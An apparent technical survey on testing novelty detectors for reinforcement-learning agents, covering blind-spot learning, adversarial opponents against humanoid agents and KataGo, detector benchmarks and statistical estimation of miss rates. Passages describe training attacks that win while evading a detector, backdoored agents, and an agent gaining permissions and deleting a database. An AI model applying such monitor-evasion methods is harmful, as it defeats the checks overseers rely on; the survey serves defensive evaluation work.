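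The detector receives an image with one grey value per tile: 0.4 for dirt, 0.5 for lava and 0.6 for grass. Its novelty score is the sum of the tile-by-tile differences from the closest training image. New layouts of grass and dirt usually differ from the closest training layout in one or two tiles, so they score 0.2 or 0.4. The team therefore gets a 5% false alarm rate with a threshold of 0.45.

The searcher takes a layout that appeared in training with the robot in every position, and turns some tiles into lava. Each visible lava tile adds 0.1 to the score, whichever tile it replaces, so the detector accepts every layout with up to four. With 23 tiles to choose from (all but the start and the goal), there are 10,902 such layouts. In 4,707 of them, at least one of the three tiles on the robot's path is lava, and the robot drives over it. The reward favours this route because a detour through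 the next row would take six moves instead of four and earn 4 instead of 6.

The detector also misses the other 6,195 layouts, but they don't harm this robot because its path avoids the lava. If the searcher had placed the robot on random lava tiles, most of the resulting states would be ones the robot never reaches from its usual start.

The novelty score even falls at the moment of harm. If there is only one lava tile, the robot covers it while driving over it, so the image is identical to a training image and scores 0. Yet five lava tiles in a far corner would set off the alarm. Checking whether the robot moves as expected or how much reward it earns would not help, because this lava doesn't affect its movement and the reward is 6 with or without the damage. Someone who knows about lava has to judge the robot's actions.

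### Learning blind spots from demonstrations and corrections

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, get these judgements from an oracle that can perceive more than the agent. In their example, a car learns to drive in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't tell an ambulance from any other large white vehicle, so it keeps driving instead of pulling over. The paper calls an observation a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces that observation.

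The agent can collect labels in two ways:

- **Corrections:** The agent acts while the oracle watches. If the oracle steps in, the agent records its intended action as unacceptable, and otherwise as acceptable.
- **Demonstrations:** The oracle acts, and the agent compares each action with the one it would have chosen. It records a match as acceptable and a mismatch as unacceptable.

Both kinds of feedback produce noisy labels. The car might pass nine large white vehicles safely before the tenth turns out to be an ambulance, so many acceptable labels do not prove that an observation is safe. Demonstrations also produce false warnings, because the agent's action can differ from the demonstrator's and still be acceptable.

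The method combines the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which Ipeirotis recommended for assessing human raters. The algorithm estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe observations and blind spots receive each label. Suppose it estimates that 10% of observations are blind spots, and that mismatches make up 30% of the labels for blind spots and 5% of those for safe observations. An observation with three mismatches in ten labels then has a 74% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would call it safe. For corrections, the method adds the rule that a safe observation never gets an unacceptable label, so one intervention is enough to identify a blind spot.

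A classifier then predicts which unvisited observations are blind spots. This works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size. Once deployed, the agent asks the oracle for help whenever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

### What the blind-spot experiments found

The researchers tested this on two simple games. In Catcher, the agent learned to move under falling fruit, then played a version in which it had to avoid some of the fruit. In Flappy Bird, it learned to fly high between pipes, then played a version with copper pipes that it had to approach low. The agent could observe positions but not the type of fruit or pipe. A program with full information acted as the oracle, so the experiments did not involve human feedback.

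The table shows results with a lenient oracle, which objects only to serious mistakes. A higher F1 score means better prediction of blind spots in unvisited states.

| Feedback | F1, Catcher | Reward, Flappy Bird | Steps on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | – | −316 | 0% |
| Corrections | 0.520 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.274 | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, with each mismatch reviewed | 0.152 | −373 | 5% |
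| None, always asks | – | 13 | 100% |

Reviewing the mismatches made the labels more accurate but the agent less safe. An expert flies low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations contained no examples of flying high there. Before the review, false warnings protected the agent by making it ask for help more often. Afterward, it treated the expert's states as safe, stopped asking for help, and flew high into states for which it had no labels.

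Corrections also leave out the most dangerous states, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches them. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, partly filled this gap by learning how the world changes after each action and copying each "unacceptable" label to the states that would probably have come next. This raised the reward in both games. Adding corrections to demonstrations also helped.

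The 2020 experiments also tested a demonstrator that chose randomly among acceptable actions. In Catcher, this more varied behaviour helped the classifier separate blind spots from safe observations, raising its AUROC from 0.6 to 0.96. Despite the better ranking, the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked for help less often.

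A novelty detector that used the agent's own features could not have worked in either game. A bad fruit at a given position has the same features as a good one, so the detector would have to flag both or neither. A camera that showed the type of fruit would make detection possible. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) addresses the cause by using human demonstrations to identify important features that the agent lacks.

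### Training an opponent to find failures

When several agents share an environment, a searcher can train one of them to make another fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. They kept the policy of one robot, the victim, fixed, so finding its weaknesses became an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which an opponent was rewarded for beating it. The opponent could affect the victim's observations only by moving its own body, so every state it found was reachable in the game.

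In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An adversarially trained blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. When the runner could not observe the blocker's position, the runner won 99% of games, so the blocker had been winning by confusing the runner rather than obstructing it.

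Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the victim's internal activations were unusual. They recorded 128 activation values per step during games against a normal opponent and fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to them. The negative log-likelihood under this model can serve as a novelty score. The trained opponents produced the most unusual activations on average, followed closely by opponents that moved at random. Other normal opponents produced activations almost as familiar as held-out data, except in a sumo wrestling game, where the activations were as unusual as those from random play.

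A detector built this way would probably have raised an alarm in many of the games, but in sumo it would also have flagged ordinary opponents. The results are averages, so they do not give a miss rate at any threshold. An alarm would be weak evidence of danger, since random opponents looked nearly as strange as trained ones but won less than 1% of the sumo and blocking games.

The test was also easy for a detector, because the opponents were not trained to look normal. An adaptive attack would reward the opponent for winning and penalize it for high novelty scores. If the opponent still won with low novelty scores, its games would contain the states a safety team most needs to see, where the agent fails and the detector does not flag it.

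### Attacks on Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, applied the same idea to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and explores many possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained an opponent that could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Although this opponent loses to human amateurs, it won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is already enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo used ten million.

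Wang and colleagues' adversary against KataGo made only legal moves, and human experts could copy its strategy. They contrast this with an attack that adds two moves to a board, which can create a position where KataGo appears to have just made a bad move that it would not have played.

KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A detector that used this confidence would have flagged the danger too late. Some of the network's activations differed between a position with a ring and an almost identical one without, but the researchers found this difference by comparing known examples. As with Balachandran's image networks, a detector fitted only to familiar data might not give those activations any special weight.

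The opponent's play was so odd that a detector trained on KataGo's own games might have flagged it early. The detector might also have flagged beginners, whom KataGo beats easily. The win rates from Wang and colleagues and from later attacks can't settle either point, because they measure how often KataGo lost, not whether a detector would have flagged the play.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. This stopped the original attack, but in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents that beat the improved program. The team also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, and the other used a different type of neural network.

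| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used rings of different shapes. People see little difference between the shapes and can easily defend against all of them, but learning to handle one did not reliably protect the programs from the next. The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when its target used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. A team that adds known misses to a detector's training data should therefore test it with a new search, since learning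 to catch the old misses may be just as easy.

### How researchers test detectors for agents

Most tests of agent detectors use disturbances researchers choose in advance. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed physical parameters or corrupted the agent's observations. Nasvytis and colleagues object that such tests usually add independent noise at each step or make a constant change. Dust on a camera lens, by contrast, causes related errors in successive images.

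They trained agents with independent noise, then switched to correlated noise partway through a run:

noise now = φ × noise one or two steps earlier + a new random value.

They illustrate this with φ = 0.95, so most of each error carries over. The aim was to test whether a detector responds to the new pattern rather than to the arrival of noise.

The leading detector at the time, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action, then measures the prediction error. Its average AUROC was 0.51 on pure noise signals, 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state. DEXTER, a detector introduced in the same study, looks for unusual patterns over the last ten steps. It scored 0.89 and 0.83 on the two pure noise signals and up to 0.99 on noisy observations, but as low as 0.51 when noise disturbed the state of a simulated robot arm.

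The ranking reversed on older tests with severe disturbances. When a disturbance strongly affected a cart balancing a pole, PEDM had an AUROC of at least 0.90, while DEXTER's was at most 0.71. The best detector depended on the kind of outlier, as it did in Yoon and colleagues' image searches.

Agent detectors also need to raise the alarm in time. Nasvytis and colleagues add up the evidence over a run with a method called CUSUM:

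S now = max(0, S before + current novelty score − average familiar score).

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit. Suppose the average familiar score is 0.40, a disturbance raises every score to 0.45, and the limit is 0.5. Each score may look normal on its own, but S passes the limit on the eleventh step. With a limit meant to give false alarms in 1% of familiar runs, DEXTER took about 20 to 28 steps to detect the correlated noise signals. PEDM did not detect them before the runs ended. Even 20 steps may be too slow if the disturbance can cause harm sooner.

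Later papers on such detectors include *DEEDEE* (2025), which targets changed dynamics, and *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated Moon landing. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. PEDM did best when the dynamics changed, but had a trade-off with delay. A detector that models the density of states did best on a stuck actuator.

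*Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds noise to actions and reports an AUROC that rises with the amount of noise, reaching 1.0 at the highest level. This perfect score shows that the detector can recognise large changes, which are easy to detect, but a searcher would look for small changes that cause harm.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) comes closer to combining detection with an active opponent. It scores each step taken by an agent with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, in some cases through an opponent's moves. In those cases the opponent uses a trigger planted in advance, whereas Gleave and colleagues' opponents had to discover a weakness that nobody had planted.

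## Estimating a miss rate from search results

A search for misses produces a list of inputs that the detector wrongly accepted. A team deciding whether to deploy the system also needs to know how often such inputs will occur. Three figures can come out of a search, and they are easy to confuse:

- **Yield** is the share of the proposed cases that turned out to be misses. It depends on the searcher's skill as well as on the detector.
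- **The miss rate** is the share of outliers that the detector misses when the outliers come from a stated distribution, such as everything unfamiliar that a fleet of cars will photograph in a year.
- **The worst case** is the most serious miss in a stated set, such as all the images that a generator can draw. It carries no information about frequency, and a search only finds the worst case it happened to reach.

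The 27% that Attenberg and colleagues reported for Beat the Machine was a yield, so better players would have raised it without any change to the classifier.

### Random testing and the 3/n bound

The simplest way to estimate a miss rate is to draw outliers at random from the stated distribution and count the misses. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if n trials produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

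In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch et al. (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication. The rule says that if an event has not occurred in n trials, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30. If a detector catches all of 3,000 outliers, the rule supports a miss rate below 0.1%. Supporting a bound of one in a million would require three million outliers without a miss.

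Here n is the number of outliers, not images. Suppose the traffic-sign team takes its 10,000 images from random camera footage, and 1% of them show something unfamiliar. If people check the images and find no misses, the bound on misses per image is 0.03%. But only 100 of the images were outliers, so the bound on the miss rate is 3%.

Measuring a small rate takes more trials than bounding it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about ten million random trials.

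Adding up separate bounds also wastes information, because each bound is conservative and the excess accumulates, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If ten kinds of outlier are equally common and the detector misses none in 1,000 trials of each, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.3% for each kind, and the average of the bounds is also 0.3%. Pooling the 10,000 trials gives a bound of 0.03%.

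### Reweighting the results of a search

Importance sampling lets a team test suspicious cases more often and then correct for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in use, Q(x) the probability that the search proposes it, and m(x) the probability that the detector misses it. Then

miss rate = Σ P(x) m(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × m(x).

The second sum is an average over cases drawn from Q. A team can therefore estimate it by giving every miss the weight P(x)/Q(x), adding up the weights and dividing by the number of cases tested. The estimate is correct on average if Q(x) is above zero wherever a miss could occur in use.

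The team must also be able to calculate Q(x), or at least its ratio to P(x). Nobody can calculate the probability that a player of Beat the Machine submits a particular page, so this method can't turn the players' 27% into an error rate.

Suppose the outliers fall into two regions, and the team tests 1,000 cases from each.

| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers in use | 99% | 1% | 100% |
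| Miss probability | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.000599 |
| Cases tested | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected misses | 0.1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| Weight of each miss | 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 | 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 | – |
| Expected weighted misses | 0.198 | 1 | 1.198 |

The expected yield is 50.1/2,000, or 2.5%, about 42 times the true miss rate. The weighted total gives 1.198/2,000 = 0.000599, which equals the true miss rate.

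The estimate is right only on average. About 90% of such tests find no miss in region A, and the estimate is then close to 0.0005. A single miss in A adds 1.98/2,000 = 0.00099, which nearly triples the estimate to 0.00149. The standard error is 0.00032, more than half the miss rate, but 2,000 random trials would have a larger one, 0.00055.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of such an estimate into two parts, one from the scarcity of failures in the sample and one from uneven weights. In the example, uneven weights cause about 93% of the variance. Region A accounts for 17% of the misses in use but only 0.2% of those the search is expected to find, so finding more misses in region B would barely improve the estimate.

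### Regions that the search never samples

Now suppose that 0.1% of outliers belong to a region C, where the detector misses half of them, and that the search cannot propose cases from C. The true miss rate rises to about 0.0011, but the estimate and its standard error don't change because both depend only on the cases tested.

Yang and colleagues explain why this problem cannot be detected from the observed weights. The cases that would show it have large weights because the search rarely proposes them, so they are usually missing from the sample. The calculated variance is therefore least reliable when coverage is worst.

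An adaptive sampler can create such a gap by itself. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions. One of the samplers it compares missed the third region while adapting towards the failures it had already found, and produced a clearly biased estimate.

The usual precaution is to draw some cases from the ordinary distribution, P. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of the cases from the suspicious region and the rest from P. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half.

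This removes the bias but may not reveal the gap. With 2,000 tests and α = 0.5, on average one case comes from region C, and the chance of finding no miss there is about 61%.

Weighted misses also need their own confidence bound, because the 3/n rule and other binomial bounds assume that every miss counts equally. Dietrich and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no more than

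average weighted failure + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. (The theorem as printed puts the last term under the square root, but the proof gives this form.)

One test of the method used a simulated car that must brake behind another. The safe starting conditions were calculated from a simplified model with braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The gap between the method's bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the standard binomial bound.

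That advantage may appear only in large tests. With n = 2,000, W = 2 and no failures, the weighted bound at 95% confidence is 0.0086, nearly six times the 0.0015 that the 3/n rule gives for random trials.

### Learning where an agent fails from weaker agents

Importance sampling needs a good guess about where failures occur, which is hard to make with almost no failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, made this guess for reinforcement learning agents by learning from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent.

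The experiments used two simulations. In the first, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, an agent kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose, and falling counted as a failure. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical final humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Training a predictor on that agent's own failures would have taken far more episodes than training the agent.

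Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues used existing records of those episodes to train a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then used the network to predict failures of the final agent. The predicted probabilities don't need to be accurate, because if every prediction is ten times too high, the ranking of starting conditions and the relative chances of testing them stay the same.

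The method draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The table gives medians over five agents.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
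| Reduction in time, including training the predictor | 27 times | 61 times |

A simpler method replayed starting conditions that had caused failures in training. On the humanoid, it needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but it found none for one agent because that agent had learned to handle those starting poses.

### Sampling by the square root of the predicted risk

Estimating a failure rate requires a sample of all the failures, not just the most likely ones. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when the chance of testing a starting condition x is proportional to P(x)√f(x), where P is the distribution of starting conditions and f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. In practice they use a predicted probability, f̂(x), in place of f(x). They draw x from P, keep it with probability √f̂(x), and give each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f̂(x).

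In the two-region example, this rule assigns 82% of the tests to region A, even though a miss is 500 times as likely in B. The standard error for 2,000 tests falls from 0.00032 to 0.00027. Sampling in proportion to the risk itself would assign 83% of the tests to B. This would find more misses, but each of the rare misses in A would have a weight of 6, and the standard error would be 0.00055, the same as for random testing.

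Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of repeated runs. The predictor reduced the number from 11,000 to 750 for driving (about 14 times fewer) and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid (34 times fewer). These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, which requires finding only one region where the agent is weak.

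They argue that the reliable estimates also show good coverage, because neglecting any kind of failure would make the variance extremely large. This argument is persuasive here because they had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. A team able to run that many episodes would hardly need the method. The factor of three is also lenient, since a search that missed half of all failures could still give an estimate within it. The method did better at other tolerances too, so a gap that large is less likely, but a small one is still possible.

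The predictor helped most clearly when the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was over three times as robust as the one they would have picked from random testing. Robustness did not rise steadily during training, so picking the last version would not have been safe.

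The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns higher risk to poses far from its training examples.

A team testing a novelty detector can easily make weaker versions of it by raising the threshold. The weaker versions miss every outlier that the detector misses at its normal threshold, plus others. Those extra misses could help the team decide where to search, although the worst blind spots may lie elsewhere.

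Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept their search within the training distribution, so the failures they found were errors under familiar conditions rather than misses. Their results show how to measure rare failures when the distribution is known, but are not evidence about the miss rate under unfamiliar conditions.

### Rare-event methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied the same mathematics to language models. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when one fraction was 2/7.

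The method starts with random versions of a problem, shifts its sampling towards values that appear in failures, and reweights the results to correct for this shift. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random testing to reach the same precision. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would not show.

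The method adjusts its sampling only after a round that contains failures. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to estimate, so the savings do not extend to the rarest cases. They also aim to sample inputs in proportion to their failure probability, which is ideal when each input either always fails or never does. They roughly meet this condition by taking a majority vote over many answers. For a system with more random failures, the square-root rule would be better.

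Yang and colleagues estimate how often a language model will produce a certain kind of output for a fixed prompt, without needing to see a failure first. They use a separate score to guide changes to a copy of the model's weights until the copy often produces that kind of output. They then reweight the copy's outputs by their probability under the original model. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and deletes a database, the score could reward any delete command. The score may also reward harmless outputs, but it must not leave out whole kinds of failure.

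In the setting where the researchers could best check the answers, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even counting the work of modifying the model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar systems.

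In robotics, failures often result from a long sequence of disturbances, so the search has many more variables to control. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) relies on there usually being far fewer kinds of failure than disturbances, which lets a sampler concentrate on a few combinations of disturbances. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) scores a generator of collisions separately on its yield and on how much of the true variety of failures it covers. A generator that kept producing the same collision would have a high yield but poor coverage.

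### When nobody knows the distribution of shifts

All these methods start from a known distribution P. Uesato and colleagues had a program that generated tracks, Kim and colleagues treated every version of a problem as equally likely, and Yang and colleagues could read the probability of each output from the model. A hazardous shift is a change in P. Without a distribution over possible shifts, the weight P(x)/Q(x) has no numerator, so the search can provide examples of misses and the worst case found, but it can't estimate a miss rate.

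In the earlier gridworld, the detector accepted every layout with one to four lava tiles, and the robot drove over lava in 43% of them. That percentage would be the rate of harm only if all the layouts were equally likely.

A partial remedy is to calculate the miss rate under several stated distributions. If the lava tiles are placed at random, the robot drives over lava in 13% of layouts with one tile and 45% of those with four. For any mixture of layouts with one to four tiles, the rate lies between these figures, so a team can report that range without knowing how common each number of tiles is. The range still assumes random placement. The rate would be zero if the lava always lay in a far corner and 100% if it always lay on the robot's path.

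Importance sampling lets the team compute such ranges without running new tests, by reweighting the results it already has. In the two-region example, if region B makes up between 0.1% and 5% of outliers, the miss rate is between 0.00015 and 0.0026.

The team can also reserve a share for unlisted kinds of outlier and assume the detector misses all of them. Reserving up to 0.1% raises the upper end to about 0.0036. That extra 0.001 is larger than the whole miss rate in the original example, and it comes entirely from an untested judgement.

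### Counting the kinds of miss that remain undiscovered

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimator uses the species seen exactly once. Suppose someone has drawn n animals at random, and f₁ of them are the only members of their species in the sample. Any of those f₁ animals would have been a new species if it had been drawn last. All orders are equally likely, so the chance that the last animal was a new species is about f₁/n, and the chance for the next one is similar.

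In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. A "species" is a path through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours, a fuzzer had run an image-reading program on 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. A new kind of crash would count as a new species, so the chance of finding one can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species.

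A team could count kinds of miss in the same way. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 2,000 randomly drawn outliers, and people sort those misses into 12 kinds. If four of these kinds occur only once, the chance that the next outlier is a miss of a new kind is about 4/2,000, or 0.2%.

The estimated miss rate depends on how finely people sort the search results. Grouping all shop signs together gives fewer singletons (kinds found only once) than separating bakery signs from chemist signs. Software testers avoid this problem because a program can identify each execution path automatically.

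The estimate also applies only to the process that produced the sample. *STADS* limits its claims to inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its starting files. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources finds something the tester missed. For a generator that produces only house numbers, a low estimate means only that few new kinds of house number remain to be found.

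### How adaptive search distorts the count

The Good–Turing argument assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution. Most searches break this assumption because they use earlier results to choose later inputs. Many modern fuzzers, for example, save any input that reaches new code and create further inputs from it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the risk in such searches, because the chance of discovering a given error rises as the search adapts. An engineer who stopped when the estimate fell to an acceptable level might have needed to search orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

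In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate can instead be too high when sampling is fixed but each test can reveal several species at once. In their illustration, the hundredth run of a program enters a new part of the code and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 1,021/100, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to about a fifth.

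The correction did not solve the problem of adaptive search. On the same programs with an adaptive fuzzer, one existing estimator was always too low by a factor of at least 100. Another was too high by a factor of about 70 on average, and the corrected version was too high by a factor of about 30. Underestimates are more serious because they could lead a team to deploy an unsafe system, while overestimates waste testing time.

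Estimates from searches for misses could also be too low or too high. The bandit search that kept drawing white chihuahuas would collect many repeats and few singletons, so the count would suggest that little remained to find. Players who earn more for new kinds of error would submit mostly singletons, which would suggest that much remained. Neither estimate would reflect the outliers that the detector receives in use.

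Some researchers have proposed waiting until the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, reasoning that adaptation matters little by then. The supporting theorem applies only when all species are equally common. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan to test the idea on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance, but no results yet.

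A team that needs an estimate now can split its budget between an adaptive search and random draws from a fixed, stated distribution, then calculate the 3/n bound and the species count from the random draws alone. Any miss that only the adaptive search finds still needs fixing, and may show that the stated distribution left something out.

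## Comparing active search with fixed test sets

A team with a limited budget can spend it on a proxy test set or on a search for inputs that its detector misses. Either should help the team prepare for hazardous shifts it hasn't thought of, so the better choice is the one that more accurately predicts how the detector will perform on hazardous shifts that neither included.

### Predicting the miss rate and predicting the ranking

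A team deciding whether to deploy a particular detector needs to know its miss rate, while a team choosing among several only needs to know which is best. An evaluation can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other.

| Detector | Misses on fixed set | Yield of search | Misses on a later hazardous shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 30% | 18% |
| B | 1.2% | 12% | 9% |
| C | 1.5% | 45% | 25% |
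| D | 3.0% | 20% | 14% |
| E | 6.0% | 60% | 22% |

The search ranks the detectors in almost the right order. Its rank correlation with the last column is 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, compared with only 0.3 for the fixed set. But neither method estimates the miss rate itself well. On average, the fixed set underestimates it by 15 percentage points and the search overestimates it by 16.

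*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on evaluating language-model agents, defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between systems' ranks inside and outside the test, and argues that this should decide how people rank systems. The paper also points out that withholding a random part of the same benchmark is a weak check, because passing it is little evidence of predictive validity, even though failing it is strong evidence against it. A useful check needs to include new kinds of shift.

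### The case for fixed sets

A fixed set gives every detector the same images, so the scores are directly comparable and anyone can repeat the test. Most of the work goes into building the set, which happens only once. Three researchers had to inspect every image in NINCO, but testing another detector on it takes only some computing time. The scores also don't depend on a searcher's skill, as the results of active search can. Hu and Pang nearly doubled their success rate against one detector just by changing the optimiser.

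However, a comparable score does not necessarily predict how a detector will perform on other outliers. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) tested the ODIN detector on 150 sets of outliers, and the detector's AUROC ranged from about 0.57 to 1. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) shows the extreme case with artificial points in a plane. The softmax confidence score had an AUROC of 0 when the outliers lay far from the border between the classes, where the classifier was most confident, and 1 when they lay close to it.

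Detector rankings are also unstable. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared 40 methods and found that their ranking could differ considerably between datasets. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested seven detectors that use vision-language models such as CLIP. The ranking reversed repeatedly across 17 collections of familiar data, and every detector missed more than 80% of outliers on at least one collection. Changing only the vision-language model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

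They attribute this to the detectors using different evidence. The MaxLogit detector measures how strongly an image matches its best class name, while the MCM detector measures how far the best match stands out from the others. On a collection of bird species, MaxLogit missed about 2% of outliers and MCM about 23%, but on ImageNet MCM did better.

These reversals are a strong reason not to pick a detector from a public leaderboard. They are weaker evidence against a fixed test set that a team builds for its own system, because most of the reversals came from changing the familiar data or the model, and the team would keep both the same.

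### The case for searching

A search can find cases that nobody had collected, such as the multilingual pornography that players found in Beat the Machine. It can also reveal differences between detectors that tie on a fixed test set, as Yoon and colleagues' generator search did.

Separating detectors with similar scores on a fixed test set takes a lot of labelled data. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as much test data to detect. A team comparing detectors that each miss 1% or 2% of a fixed set faces the same problem. Active search finds more misses per labelled image, so differences between detectors show up with fewer labels.

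Separating detectors is useful only if the resulting ranking is correct. Uesato and colleagues could check this for the humanoid agents, 36 of which random testing had failed to separate, because they had measured the true failure rates under a known distribution. Yoon and colleagues had no such check. The two best detectors swapped places when the generator produced faces instead of house numbers, so at least one of the two rankings must be wrong for any given hazard.

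### Attackers and natural change

Some researchers, including Lorenz and colleagues, do not consider resistance to a deliberate attacker the main goal of a novelty detector. There is evidence for treating this resistance separately from the ability to notice natural change. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 525 image classifiers and concluded that adversarial training is irrelevant to detecting new classes.

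The opposing view is that safety depends on the worst case. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, argue that average performance is much less interesting than adversarial performance for critical systems that interact with people. This is convincing when those people may want the system to fail, but less so when the difficulty comes from natural conditions, such as a snowstorm obscuring a camera's view.

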